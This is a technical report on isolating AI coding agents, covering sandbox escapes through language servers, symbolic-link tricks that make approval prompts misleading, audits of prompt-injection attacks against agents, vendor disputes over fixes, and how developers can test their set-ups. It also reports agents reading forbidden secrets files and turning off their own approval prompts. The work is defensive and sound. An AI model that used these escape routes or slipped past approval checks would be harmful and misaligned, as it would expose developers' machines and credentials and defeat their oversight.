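One participant in the later part of *Build Security* suggested that a sandboxed language server could still provide an escape channel. An editor might read or write files when the server requests it, assuming that the server already has the user's full rights. Malicious code inside the sandbox could pose as the server and make the same requests, making the editor a "confused deputy" that uses its own rights on the code's behalf. The participant was guessing about what the protocol allows, but it does include a request for the editor to apply changes to files. An editor that works with a sandboxed server should therefore refuse changes outside the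 project.

The alternative is to put the language server in its own container, treat it as trusted, and have it send each build step to the sandbox. This keeps the project's code away from the connection to the editor. But the server must be able to run build steps somewhere else, and the participant didn't know whether rust-analyzer could.

Both sides of this exchange agreed that a more ordinary leak, a build script sending the repository's contents to the internet, mattered more. *Sandboxed wrappers for Cargo and rust-analyzer on Linux*, a thread about a working tool, describes one way to prevent it. The wrapper first downloads the dependencies with network access, then starts rust-analyzer in a sandbox without network access. Each command can access only the files it needs. By version 0.3.0, the wrappers could replace Cargo and rust-analyzer in most practical workflows.

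According to one participant, members of the Rust project's security team don't want to treat the compiler as a barrier against untrusted code. The sandbox therefore has to contain the compiler even if a malicious source file compromises it.

### Protecting files by what they are

An agent's maker can also stop the agent from writing to files that host programs take instructions from. According to Commey, such rules usually fail because they check the name of an object, which another program later finds by some other means. For example, six coding assistants wrote through a symbolic link in the project to a file in the user's home folder, while their approval prompts showed only the link's name. The rules can also fail on macOS, which by default treats capital and small letters in file names as the same.

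Commey's macOS prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), resolves the name first. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't even read the project directly. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that works out which file the request would reach, decides whether to permit it, and confirms when acting that it has reached the same file. Like Hardy's compiler, the broker is a deputy with more rights than its caller, but it has the check that the compiler lacked.

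ZTAC's 26 default rules are an example of a reasonable list. The broker refuses all direct writes to Git's usual metadata folder. It asks for approval before the agent writes shell scripts or automated build workflows, or writes to the settings folders of VS Code, JetBrains editors, Cursor and Claude Code. The rules also cover the files that other tools use to recognise repositories and virtual environments, whatever the folder is called. They apply even to files that don't exist yet, the case Claude Code had missed.

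Commey tested ZTAC against 74 attacks, including replays of 10 public incidents.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| The same list with a typical command sandbox | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

ZTAC contained all ten replayed incidents. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted server. ZTAC also held 14 attacks for a person to review, so those failed only if the reviewer refused them.

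These are good results, but Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and the comparison used a typical sandbox rather than the commercial products. The most persuasive detail is that Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the tests and reviewing the code, and seven of them were instances of the gap between names and objects that ZTAC was meant to close. A vendor adding a few protected paths to a product under deadline is unlikely to do better.

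ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 complete workflows. One likely reason is that the programs it starts can't start other programs, which build tools do constantly. Speed was less of a problem, with a typical delay of 4 milliseconds for a request and up to about 18 for starting a program. ZTAC does not try to protect against malicious files that were in the repository before the agent began and are run by the developer's own tools.

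Git's settings and hooks need particular care because Git doesn't track changes to them. Zed's advice to read the list of changes before committing is good practice for source code, but that list never includes changes to these files. Making all of Git's metadata read-only would prevent the agent from committing its work. A sandbox can instead leave the history writable and protect the settings and hooks.

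### Giving host tools the agent's limits

Cohen and colleagues recommend that, where possible, helper programs run under the same policy as the agent. ZTAC does this for the programs it starts, by translating the broker's rules into a Seatbelt profile for each one. It can't do this for a language server that the editor starts.

A dev container solves much of this because most editor extensions, and the language servers they start, run inside it with the project. The agent's code then gains little extra access when a language server runs it, provided the server has no more network access or credentials than the agent. But if the agent's commands run in a sandbox with network access blocked, and the language server runs in the same container but outside that sandbox with network access open, a build script can send out data that the agent couldn't.

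On a host without containers, turning off build scripts and macros in the language server removes the danger but causes false errors and missing completions. That may be acceptable while an agent works unattended, since nobody is using the completions.

### Recording who wrote a file

Every list of protected files depends on someone knowing which files matter. Cohen and colleagues propose that products instead track whether each file came with the repository or was created by the user or the agent. The security software would log any case in which a program outside the sandbox reads something the agent wrote and then runs a command. The proposal has merit because this sequence occurred in each of Pillar's findings, and a monitor could have logged it without anyone knowing in advance about an obscure Git setting.

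ZTAC keeps part of such a record. The broker signs an entry for each request before carrying it out, and links the entries so that later changes to them can be detected. It also stores a fingerprint of each file the agent has written, a short value that changes if the contents do, so that the agent can read back its own work without approval. A host program could use the same fingerprints to decline to load settings that match an agent's last write until the developer has seen them.

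A log alone does not prevent problems. Cohen and colleagues note that a host program may pick up the agent's file microseconds after the agent writes it, so a person would learn of the problem only afterwards. Normal use also makes a file's origin harder to determine, for example when a developer corrects two lines of an agent's file or merges it with a colleague's version.

Records work best for files that an agent rarely has reason to change, such as hooks and editor settings, because a warning about them would be unusual enough to notice. But developers expect the agent to write source code and the language server to analyse it, so they would soon ignore a warning that appeared each time the server ran an agent-written macro. Protection from that code has to come from the sandbox around the server.

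## Trust questions, approval prompts and who must fix a flaw

Few products record who wrote a file. Most rely on the developer to decide whether to trust a folder and then approve some of the agent's actions one at a time. Some vendors have cited those decisions as a reason not to fix a reported flaw, so it matters what the trust question covered and what the approval prompt showed.

### Trusting a folder

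VS Code added Workspace Trust in version 1.57, released in 2021. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, the VS Code developer Daniel Imms recalls that many extensions and built-in features had begun to show their own warnings, and that Workspace Trust combined them into one question. The question is whether the developer trusts the people who wrote the files in a folder. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the developer often can. It also says that once the developer answers yes, "we're not going to bug you again".

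In a trusted folder, VS Code can run tasks, start a debugger, apply the project's own settings and run agents. In any other folder it uses Restricted Mode, where the developer can still read and edit files. According to the current edition of Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, Restricted Mode also turns off every extension whose maker hasn't declared support for it. The mode blocks the terminal by default, because some shells run code from the folder they start in.

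Until mid-2026, the trust question appeared when the developer first opened a folder. Among the releases of June and early July, GitHub (2026) lists a change that lets people browse a new folder before trusting it. New folders now open in Restricted Mode, with a banner from which the developer can grant trust. Earlier in the year, Imms had doubted that Microsoft would ever make this change, because it would add to the confusion.

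JetBrains' RustRover still prompts the developer, when a project is first opened, to trust it, preview it in Safe Mode or not open it. According to JetBrains, RustRover works as a text editor in Safe Mode. It doesn't start the compiler, build scripts or start-up tasks, and it turns off version control.

Both companies let developers trust a parent folder and everything in it. Imms keeps known projects in a trusted folder and unfamiliar ones in a separate folder. This works well if the two stay apart, but JetBrains's example of a trusted location is the home directory, which would cover almost anything a developer downloads. VS Code also trusts a project automatically when the developer attaches the editor to a running Docker container, on the assumption that the developer already trusts the container.

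In September 2026 Remedio disclosed a gap in VS Code's Restricted Mode that let one click on a link in an untrusted folder install an unsigned extension while the folder stayed restricted (Digital Matters' *One Link Can Bypass VS Code Workspace Trust* (2026)). Microsoft also warns in its documentation that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

### What the answer leaves out

The trust question is about the people who wrote the files already in the folder. An agent that adds files becomes another author, and it may be working from a web page or bug report the developer has never seen. If a developer trusts a colleague's repository on Monday and the agent adds a task file on Tuesday, the developer's answer on Monday was not about the new file, even though the colleague is still trustworthy.

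The developer also can't express doubt about the agent by answering no to the trust question. VS Code doesn't run agents in Restricted Mode, and Claude Code requires the developer to confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts. Everyone who uses these agents has therefore said yes, regardless of what they expect the agent to write.

The answer also extends to settings added after the developer gave it. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* states that MCP servers listed in the project's own settings inherit the folder's trust, while servers from other sources can prompt again after a configuration change. According to Microsoft (2026), Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft program, by default asks again before it runs tools from an MCP server that has been updated. An editor could also ask again when the contents of hooks or tasks change, but it couldn't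 do this for source code because an agent changes it constantly.

VS Code has one later check, added in version 1.104, in which its agent asks for confirmation before editing certain files. By default, these include files in common system folders, files whose names start with a dot, and anything outside the workspace (Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025)). The check covers the agent's editing tools, but Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that terminal commands may still change the same files and that the automatic approval modes can skip the confirmation.

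A project also shouldn't be able to turn off the checks that apply to it. Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reports that Claude Code now ignores a project setting that would disable permission prompts, and starts the session in manual mode instead.

### What an approval prompt has to show

Approval rules determine whether an agent may act without asking the user, and a sandbox limits what its actions can reach. Microsoft recommends both, partly because people pay less attention after approving many commands in a row. It also warns that a command can match an approval rule and still have unsafe effects, as Codex's Git flaw showed.

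Microsoft tells developers to check the command, path, web address and account in any prompt that does appear, and not to rely on the agent's explanation. This advice works only if the prompt is genuine and describes what will happen. Escape sequences can undermine the first condition.

A symbolic link can make an approval prompt misleading, because a program that writes to the link normally changes the file it points to. For example, an agent might ask permission to edit a settings file in the project that is actually a link to the developer's shell settings. The prompt names the project file correctly, but if the developer approves the edit, the agent changes the shell settings.

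Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports this problem in six coding assistants, which failed in different ways. A malicious repository contained a link to a file outside the workspace and instructions that led the agent to write to that file. At worst, this could give an attacker a permanent login to the developer's computer.

| Product | What the developer saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
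|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The link's name, before the write | Fixed in version 3.0, CVE-2026-50549 |
| Antigravity | The link's name, before the write | Fixed on 22 May, CVE under consideration |
| Claude Code | The link's name, before the write | Report rejected, though later versions warn |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed on 27 May, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged, no fix reported |
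| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, no fix reported |

Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer changed files before the developer could approve or reject the edit, so even a perfectly worded prompt would not have prevented this. A developer who clicks "reject" may reasonably believe that nothing has happened, but an attacker could already have used the changed file.

Claude Code's case is odd because the model had stated in its reasoning that the file was really a shell settings file, yet the approval prompt gave only the file's name in the project. Showing the developer the model's remark would help, but a security check shouldn't rely on it, because a model may not notice the next link. The program can get the real path from the operating system every time.

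Wiz recommends resolving the link before showing the prompt, warning the developer clearly if the real path is outside the workspace, and writing nothing until the developer agrees. Another program could still change the link in the short interval between the check and the write, so Commey's broker checks the file again when it acts.

Anthropic and Wiz disagree about when Claude Code began warning users about symbolic links. Anthropic told Wiz that a warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and observed the warning in versions from 2.1.173 onwards. Both could be right if the first warning missed the case that Wiz tested, though neither company says so.

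Adversa AI found a similar mismatch between what users see in a prompt and what happens when they accept it in products from six companies, including Copilot, Codex and Grok Build, which Wiz had not covered.

### Two audits of coding agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness in a broader audit, *Takedown*, which covered eight widely used agents, left unnamed while the vendors worked on the flaws. The researchers intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, watched how its settings and files changed, and studied its code where they could. They then looked for ways to combine individual weaknesses into a complete attack that started from material an outsider could control, such as a web page or a file name in a dependency.

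The researchers listed 15 security issues. In five of the eight agents, an attack could run any command on the developer's computer without any approval from the developer. In four, it could steal files from anywhere on the disk. The researchers counted seven of the eight agents as mishandling symbolic links that led outside the workspace, although one of those seven had no file tools to test.

Several of the failures were in the approval systems. One agent stored its approval setting in the project, so it could turn off its own prompts by editing a file. Another let the model decide whether a command needed approval, so a prompt injection could instruct the model to skip it. Of the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that offered tools to agents, seven did not ask for approval before an agent used those tools.

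The count of 15 issues excludes behaviour that the vendors called intended. One agent ran commands without approval by default, arguably the most dangerous choice in the study, but none of the 15 issues belongs to that agent. The issues come from five of the eight products. Two had received CVE identifiers. Three were duplicates of known problems according to the table, but the text gives the number as two.

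*Bad Vibes*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks, presented a larger collection. The two researchers had sent vendors at least 81 reports before they stopped counting. These led to 18 CVEs, or about 22%, including some that were reserved but not yet public. The talk sorts the reports into 26 about command approval (seven CVEs), 43 about file access (nine) and 13 about sandbox escapes (one). These add up to 17 CVEs, one fewer than the stated total.

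The talk's product lists show how unevenly vendors issued the identifiers.

| Product | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| All others | 24 | 11 |

About one in ten reports on the six most-reported products received a CVE, compared with nearly half of the reports on the other products. This difference is little help in judging which products are safer. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and they warn that having few CVEs probably doesn't mean an agent has few vulnerabilities. Comparing agents by their CVE counts would rank Codex above Cursor for a reason that may have nothing to do with security.

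The count of 13 sandbox escapes is probably also too low. A flaw in the file tools or command approval often gets around the sandbox as well, because the sandbox usually covers only commands.

Both audits are good evidence that the same design mistakes recur in products from different companies. They can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen or succeed in daily use, because the researchers chose well-known products and looked for flaws they had reason to expect. The number of reports also depends on how long they looked. Five of the eight agents in *Takedown* were vulnerable, but even if the eight had been a random sample, the share of all agents that are vulnerable could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Many of the tested versions are also out of date, and a newer model may not follow an injection that an older one followed.

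### The dispute over responsibility

In January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs described attackers who sent developers malicious repositories, often disguised as part of a job application. If the victim trusted the folder, VS Code processed a task file that could download and run the attacker's program. In a Hacker News discussion, Imms replied that Workspace Trust is "literally the protection here" and that the victims had clicked through it. Imms argued that turning off automatic tasks would not have protected them, because extensions can run code from a trusted folder in many other ways.

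For that attack, the argument is largely sound. The repository came from a stranger, and Restricted Mode would have kept the task from running. But critics replied that the warning read like boilerplate, and one long-time user didn't know what Restricted Mode was. The warning said the editor "may" run files automatically. Imms defended "may" as the most accurate word, since VS Code can't know what each extension will do. But developers can hardly be expected to weigh the risk of trusting a folder if Microsoft can't say what that trust allows. Opening new folders in Restricted Mode partly answered this criticism, because people can now look at the files before deciding.

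The argument is much weaker for files that an agent writes later. The developer may have been right to trust the repository, but the agent can still write a harmful file because of an instruction it read on a web page. Imms accepted part of this, saying that AI had made everything in the area more complicated and that a repository could now be malicious while containing only text. Imms also supported sandboxing, which is hard to reconcile with relying on the trust decision alone.

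Anthropic took a similar position on symbolic links, telling Wiz that the flaw was outside its threat model because the developer had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. But the developer had approved an edit to a different file, so the approval doesn't support Anthropic's position. The argument about trusting the folder is stronger, but a developer can trust a project's authors without having checked everything the project includes. Lee and colleagues point out that a harmless project can contain a malicious dependency, whose author the developer may never have heard of.

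AWS, by contrast, fixed a flaw in its handling of project-supplied MCP servers, and the flaw received a CVE even though it also required a trusted folder.

Google left Pillar's two Antigravity findings unpatched, including the one about task files, arguing that the flaws were difficult to exploit. It accepted both as valid vulnerabilities and praised the quality of the reports. Cohen and colleagues quote Google's explanation for one of the flaws, which was that an attack needed social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing a prompt injection.

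Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for people who use these agents, The Next Web reports. Jamf's findings support Pillar, because real attackers were already persuading developers to trust such repositories. Google is right that the injection must also work, which may justify a lower rating but is a weak reason to leave a known route open.

The best evidence against Google's position is how it handled the symbolic-link attack on Antigravity. That attack also began with a malicious repository and text that steered the agent, and Google fixed it in under three months. There may be a good technical reason for treating the two cases differently, such as the number of legitimate projects that depend on automatic tasks, but the reason Google gave doesn't explain the difference.

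This kind of inconsistency is common. Hyrax's *AI Coding Agent Sandbox Escapes* (2026) describes a separate Windows flaw that could make several agents run a program supplied by the repository instead of the installed one. GitHub accepted the report, paid for it and then lowered its severity. OpenAI closed the report as not applicable, and Google acknowledged the exposure but gave no date for a fix. AWS fixed the flaw in Kiro and published it with a severity score of 8.8. Hyrax, which sells code review, also cites a July 2026 NCC Group paper that found disagreement within vendors about whether a behaviour is intended or a vulnerability.

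A vendor that pays for a report or patches a flaw found the report useful, but did not necessarily accept blame. OpenAI paid Pillar for the Docker finding but classed it as informational. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report about a problem, but says it had already added a warning about it. The payments are also modest. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received around $50,000 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor, or roughly $1,000 for each of their 48 reports on those companies' products.

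The cases suggest that responsibility should depend on who has the relevant information. A developer usually knows where a repository came from and whether they meant to run it, so it's reasonable to hold them to their answer to a trust question. Only the product can detect where a link leads, which file the agent has just changed, or whether a write has already happened, so only the vendor can prevent harm that depends on one of those facts. Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to project files, asking that products require explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that the host will run automatically.

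A vendor that fixes a flaw should publish a CVE identifier and the first safe version, even if it disputes that the flaw is a vulnerability. Many organisations use CVE records to decide which updates are urgent, so an update without one may stay uninstalled on a developer's computer for weeks.

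## Choosing an isolation set-up and checking it

Vendors can take months to fix a flaw, and they decline to fix some. Developers don't have to wait for a fix, because they choose where an agent runs and which connections it keeps. The usual choices are a restricted process on the host, a container with an attached editor, a virtual machine with a shared folder, and a separate machine whose results come back as changes to review.

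The table shows how each set-up affects the seven channels under typical default settings, with no editor attached to the virtual machine or the separate machine.

| Channel | Restricted process | Container with attached editor | Virtual machine with shared folder | Separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal input | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Terminal output | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed |
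| Clipboard | Narrowed | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Editor bridge | Narrowed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Remote session | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Local service | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Closed |
| Project file | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Narrowed |

A container isolates programs more strongly than process rules do, but it has the most open channels here, with three of its four coming from the attached editor. Having more channels doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a process sandbox often lets commands read the developer's SSH keys, while a container holds only the files that someone put there.

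"Open" for terminal input on the host describes the worst case. An agent can close that channel by starting each command in a new session, and many Linux distributions now block TIOCSTI.

### What the process sandboxes cover

The sandbox in Claude Code is off by default and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the agent's file tools, hooks, local MCP servers and language servers run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore describes it as insufficient on its own for unattended work. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package still in preview, applies the same kind of restrictions to the whole Claude Code process.

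Codex turns its sandbox on by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that the sandbox limits both the commands Codex starts and its built-in file operations.

Cursor's sandbox blocks the network and limits writing to the workspace, but by default it lets commands read files across the computer. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a setting, available since version 3.23, that limits reading to the workspace too. If a command needs full access and the user agrees, Cursor runs it outside the sandbox.

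### Why lists of dangers fall behind

A sandbox can allow only the operations on a list, or allow everything except a list of known dangers. The second approach, called allow-by-default, requires whoever writes the list to know every operation that could lead outside the sandbox. On a modern desktop, that includes every background service, every way to mount a disk and every way to launch a program. Each new version of the operating system can add more, and the sandbox permits them until someone notices the danger and updates the list. Two features that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together.

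Cohen and colleagues found that Antigravity's macOS profile permitted everything by default and left available system features that could run code outside the sandbox. They point out that agents make this weakness worse because a model can adapt and retry when an attempt fails.

Most products combine the two approaches. Claude Code blocks network access and most writing by default but permits reading almost everywhere. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each one. For some credentials, Claude Code can give the command a placeholder and have a proxy outside the sandbox insert the real value, but only in requests to approved servers. This lets the command sign in without receiving the real credential.

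Inside the workspace, these products protect only the files and folders on a list, and the agent may write to anything else. Cursor protects VS Code's settings and Git's hooks, among other files, but leaves its own folders for rules, commands, skills and agents writable. Anthropic protects Claude Code's folders for commands, skills and agents. Cursor's choice is convenient for developers who ask the agent to write its own instructions, but they should read the files in those folders after a session, because a later session may follow them.

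Such a list can become outdated within a single session. On Linux, Anthropic's runtime determines at startup which files to protect, so it doesn't cover repositories the agent creates or downloads later. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens.

### What deny-by-default rules break

Deny-by-default rules are safer, but they block legitimate work their author didn't foresee. The table gives examples from Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code.

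| What fails | Why | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The JavaScript test program Jest | Its file watcher, Watchman, doesn't work in the sandbox | Run Jest without Watchman |
| Git over SSH on macOS | It can't sign in to the sandbox's proxy | Use HTTPS |
| Most database clients | They ignore the proxy, and the sandbox has no other route out | Run one reviewed script outside the sandbox |
| Some merges in Git | They replace a protected file | The developer runs the merge |
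| Clipboard tools | They may be unable to reach the system clipboard | Use Claude Code's own copy command |

Errors caused by a sandbox don't always mention it. According to Apache Magpie, they look like unrelated bugs, such as a network port already in use. A developer who has spent an afternoon on one of these may turn the sandbox off entirely, which, as Zed's documentation points out, makes it ineffective.

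Small exceptions make this less likely. Allowing one more folder or server keeps a command in the sandbox, while excluding the command gives it the developer's full access. An example from OpenAI shows that a Codex permission profile can make the dev container settings read-only and hide files containing secrets while the rest of the workspace stays writable. Claude Code's auto mode can allow access to a server for a single command after a separate model has reviewed the request.

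The strictest network setting in Docker's agent sandboxes blocks connections even to the model provider until the developer adds a rule to allow them. Arrange Act Assert suggests starting with the middle setting, which allows common development services. Its default list of allowed services needs some trimming, because Docker warns that it includes broad entries, such as one for all Google APIs.

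### Containers built for agents

Trail of Bits publishes a dev container for reviewing unfamiliar code with Claude Code's permission prompts turned off. The company's *Claude Code in a devcontainer* describes it as "filesystem isolation but not complete sandboxing". The container cannot access the host's Docker socket by default, but its network is open.

In *Add threat model section to README*, DarkaMaul explains that the project's main aim is to stop Claude Code from running arbitrary commands on the host. DarkaMaul also notes that the SSH agent is available inside the container. Malicious code in a client's repository could therefore sign in to other machines as the person reviewing it. This is a substantial gap for a container meant for security audits, and turning off SSH agent forwarding closes it.

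Elliot, in *Developer Machine Sandboxing*, warns that dev containers aren't designed as security sandboxes and recommends removing passwordless administrator rights. Trail of Bits keeps those rights and suggests setting up a firewall from inside the container. An agent with administrator rights may be able to change that firewall, so it's safer to filter traffic outside the container. Elliot recommends a proxy for everyday work, because developers can't install packages if the network is cut off completely.

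### Virtual machines and what they share

The agent has administrator rights inside Docker's agent sandboxes, and Docker relies on the virtual machine's boundary to protect the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the connections that cross this boundary. The connection to the host's SSH agent is on by default. Programs inside the virtual machine can also write text to the host's clipboard but can't read what is already there. Local MCP servers registered through Docker's gateway run on the host.

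The developer chooses how the agent gets the project. With a direct mount, the agent's edits change the host's files immediately. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and the developer fetches its commits. The developer can also choose not to share a project folder.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes SharedRoot, an escape that researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed in July 2026. The user had connected only one folder, but the agent reached files across the Mac because its virtual machine shared the whole file system. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, but people who run it locally remain exposed unless they harden it themselves.

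A stronger virtual machine wouldn't restrict everything Cowork does, because the agent's loop now runs outside it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the loop itself reads and writes files in connected folders, and the application's permission system limits those actions.

Virtual machines needn't be slow. Alderson recommends disposable ones that start from a saved snapshot, which takes seconds on a fast computer.

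### A separate machine and reviewed changes

If the agent runs on a separate machine, the developer's editor and Git don't read its files until the developer accepts the changes. Cloud versions of coding agents work this way. OpenAI runs Codex cloud in containers that have no access to the developer's computer, and packages can be installed over the network before the agent starts work. Anthropic says that in its cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the developer's GitHub token outside the sandbox and gives the agent a credential with narrower access.

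Docker's clone mode offers a similar workflow on one computer. It protects the original project from changes, but the agent can still read it, including files that Git ignores. These files often contain passwords, so Docker advises keeping secrets outside the project folder.

A reviewer can miss a harmful line, and code that the developer accepts will eventually run on the host or in production. Waiting for changes to come back also slows quick experiments.

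For attended work on a familiar project, a restricted process with few exceptions is a reasonable choice. For unfamiliar code or unattended work, a virtual machine with a private clone or a separate machine is safer. A dev container suits teams that want everyone to use the same tools, but the connections it inherits need attention.

Organisations also have to consider which set-up they can enforce. Claude Code can make its own command sandbox compulsory, but it can't require developers to work in a container. Anthropic recommends using device management or software allowlists to enforce container use.

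### A worked example

Suppose a developer on a Linux laptop runs an agent in a dev container with VS Code attached. The container has the laptop's Docker socket so tests can start a database. VS Code forwards the developer's SSH key through the SSH agent, and the terminal lets programs read and write the clipboard.

The container has 12 connections to the laptop:

- Docker's socket
- the SSH agent, the GPG agent, and the credential helpers for Git and Docker
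- clipboard access through the terminal
- the editor's command socket, browser helper and display connection
- the editor's main connection
- terminal output
- the shared project folder

The developer can decide what to remove first by scoring each step from 1 to 10 for the harm it prevents and from 1 to 5 for the inconvenience it causes, then dividing the harm score by the inconvenience score. The scores below are rough judgements for this one developer.

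| Step | Harm prevented | Convenience lost | Ratio | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Docker's socket | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Stop sharing keys and credentials | 8 | 2 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Block clipboard access through the terminal | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Remove the editor's helper connections and display | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Stop attaching the editor | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

Removing Docker's socket closes only one connection, but it comes first because the other steps achieve little while the socket remains. A program in the container could use Docker to reach the laptop's files, including the keys. After the socket is removed, the tests can still use a database if the developer starts it from the laptop in a second container. The agent can no longer build container images, so a project that needs the agent to build them is better served by a virtual machine with its own Docker service.

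Without the keys and credentials, the agent can't push its commits, so the developer has to push them from the laptop. Someone who wants the agent to open pull requests unattended might score the lost convenience at 4 instead of 2. The ratio would then fall to 2.0, and this step would move from second place to fourth.

Blocking clipboard access causes little inconvenience because the developer can still select text in the terminal and copy it. Removing the helper connections is more noticeable because links in the container no longer open in the laptop's browser.

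The last step can increase the risk if the developer then opens the project in an ordinary editor window on the laptop, where language servers and extensions may run the agent's files. It helps only if the developer keeps that editor in Restricted Mode or runs it in a second container. Otherwise it's better to stop after four steps, which leaves three connections.

The agent needs some way to show its output and deliver its work, so the last two connections can be narrowed but not removed. The developer can filter the output, and either make the project's settings files read-only or replace the shared folder with a private clone.

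Internet access isn't among the 12 because it doesn't lead to the laptop. The agent could still use it to send out the source code, so the container also needs a list of permitted servers.

### Taking an inventory

Listing a set-up's connections from inside the agent's shell can reveal any that nobody chose. The list should cover environment variables, sockets, shared folders and any host ports the agent can reach. For VS Code, the 13 variables that Demmel's container settings clear or blank make a good checklist. The list should also include MCP servers and hooks, because they may run on the host even when the agent's commands don't.

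Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the vendor which files the agent can write, which host programs trust those files, which local services the agent can reach and which commands skip approval. A vendor that can't answer these questions probably hasn't tested the isolation boundary.

### Confirming that the sandbox refuses access

Demmel's method of trying actions that should fail also works for other sandboxes. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* includes a step to check that the installation "actually denies what it claims to". Suitable tests are creating an empty file in the home folder, reading a dummy credential file and contacting a harmless website that isn't on the permitted list. The developer should confirm that the same actions work outside the sandbox, because a mistyped path also produces an error.

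In Claude Code, the agent has to run these tests because, according to Anthropic, commands the developer types at the agent's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If a command fails, Claude may offer to repeat it without the sandbox. The developer should decline, because the retry would not test the sandbox.

A coding agent can start normally even when its sandbox isn't working. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. One setting makes it exit instead, and another stops the agent from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should turn on both.

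One early test may not be enough for rules that the agent itself enforces. *Impossible to hide secret* (Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studied 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems with AI code editors. In one post, a developer complained that GitHub Copilot had read a file of secrets despite a rule against it. The researchers reproduced the problem. After two rounds of follow-up prompts about a database fault, Copilot read the file and tried to change it. The posts can't show how common such failures are, but the case is a good reason to repeat the test late in a long session. It is also a reason to prefer rules that the operating system enforces, since these don't depend on the agent's behaviour.

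### Reviewing changed settings

After a session, the developer should review the settings files before committing, building or opening the project in an editor on the host, because any of these actions may run them. Docker's list of such files includes build files, editor tasks, automated workflows, agents' settings and Git hooks. The hooks need a separate check because Git doesn't track them. Docker advises treating these files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

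Developers can spot changes more easily if they record fingerprints of these files before the session, store them where the agent can't write, and compare them afterwards. Anthropic also recommends that developers review anything the session created after an unattended run on Linux, since Anthropic's runtime may not have protected files in new repositories.

Rebuilding a container may not remove an unwanted setting. The Trail of Bits container keeps Claude Code's settings and the GitHub login in storage that a rebuild doesn't erase, so the developer has to review or delete that storage separately.

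### Logging what host programs run

An agent's own log covers only part of a possible escape. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company logs Codex's actions so that it can audit them. Such a log may record that an agent wrote a task file, but not that the editor, a separate program, later ran the task.

To link a file the agent wrote to a program that later ran on the host, a defender needs a list of the files the agent wrote and a log of the programs that started on the host. The operating system can provide the log, for example through Linux's audit system. It is worth investigating when an editor or Git starts a program that is on the list of files. The agent may also write a settings file that names an ordinary program stored elsewhere, which won't be on the list, so the log should include which program started which, and with what options.

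These logs also need protection. Alderson points out that an agent's logs can contain passwords that appeared in error messages or that the developer pasted by accident. The logs should stay outside the workspace, and the logging program should remove recognisable secrets before storing each entry.

### Repeating the checks after updates

An update to the agent, the editor, Docker or the operating system can change what the sandbox blocks. Anthropic's version notes for Claude Code include changes that tightened the sandbox and others that loosened it. Version 2.1.285 stopped a project's settings from overriding a developer's choice to forbid retries outside the sandbox. Strict mode used to sandbox commands typed by the developer in every session, but since version 2.1.260 it does so only in some.

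A short script makes it practical to repeat the tests after every update. The script should be in a folder the agent can read but not change, so that it can't edit its own test.
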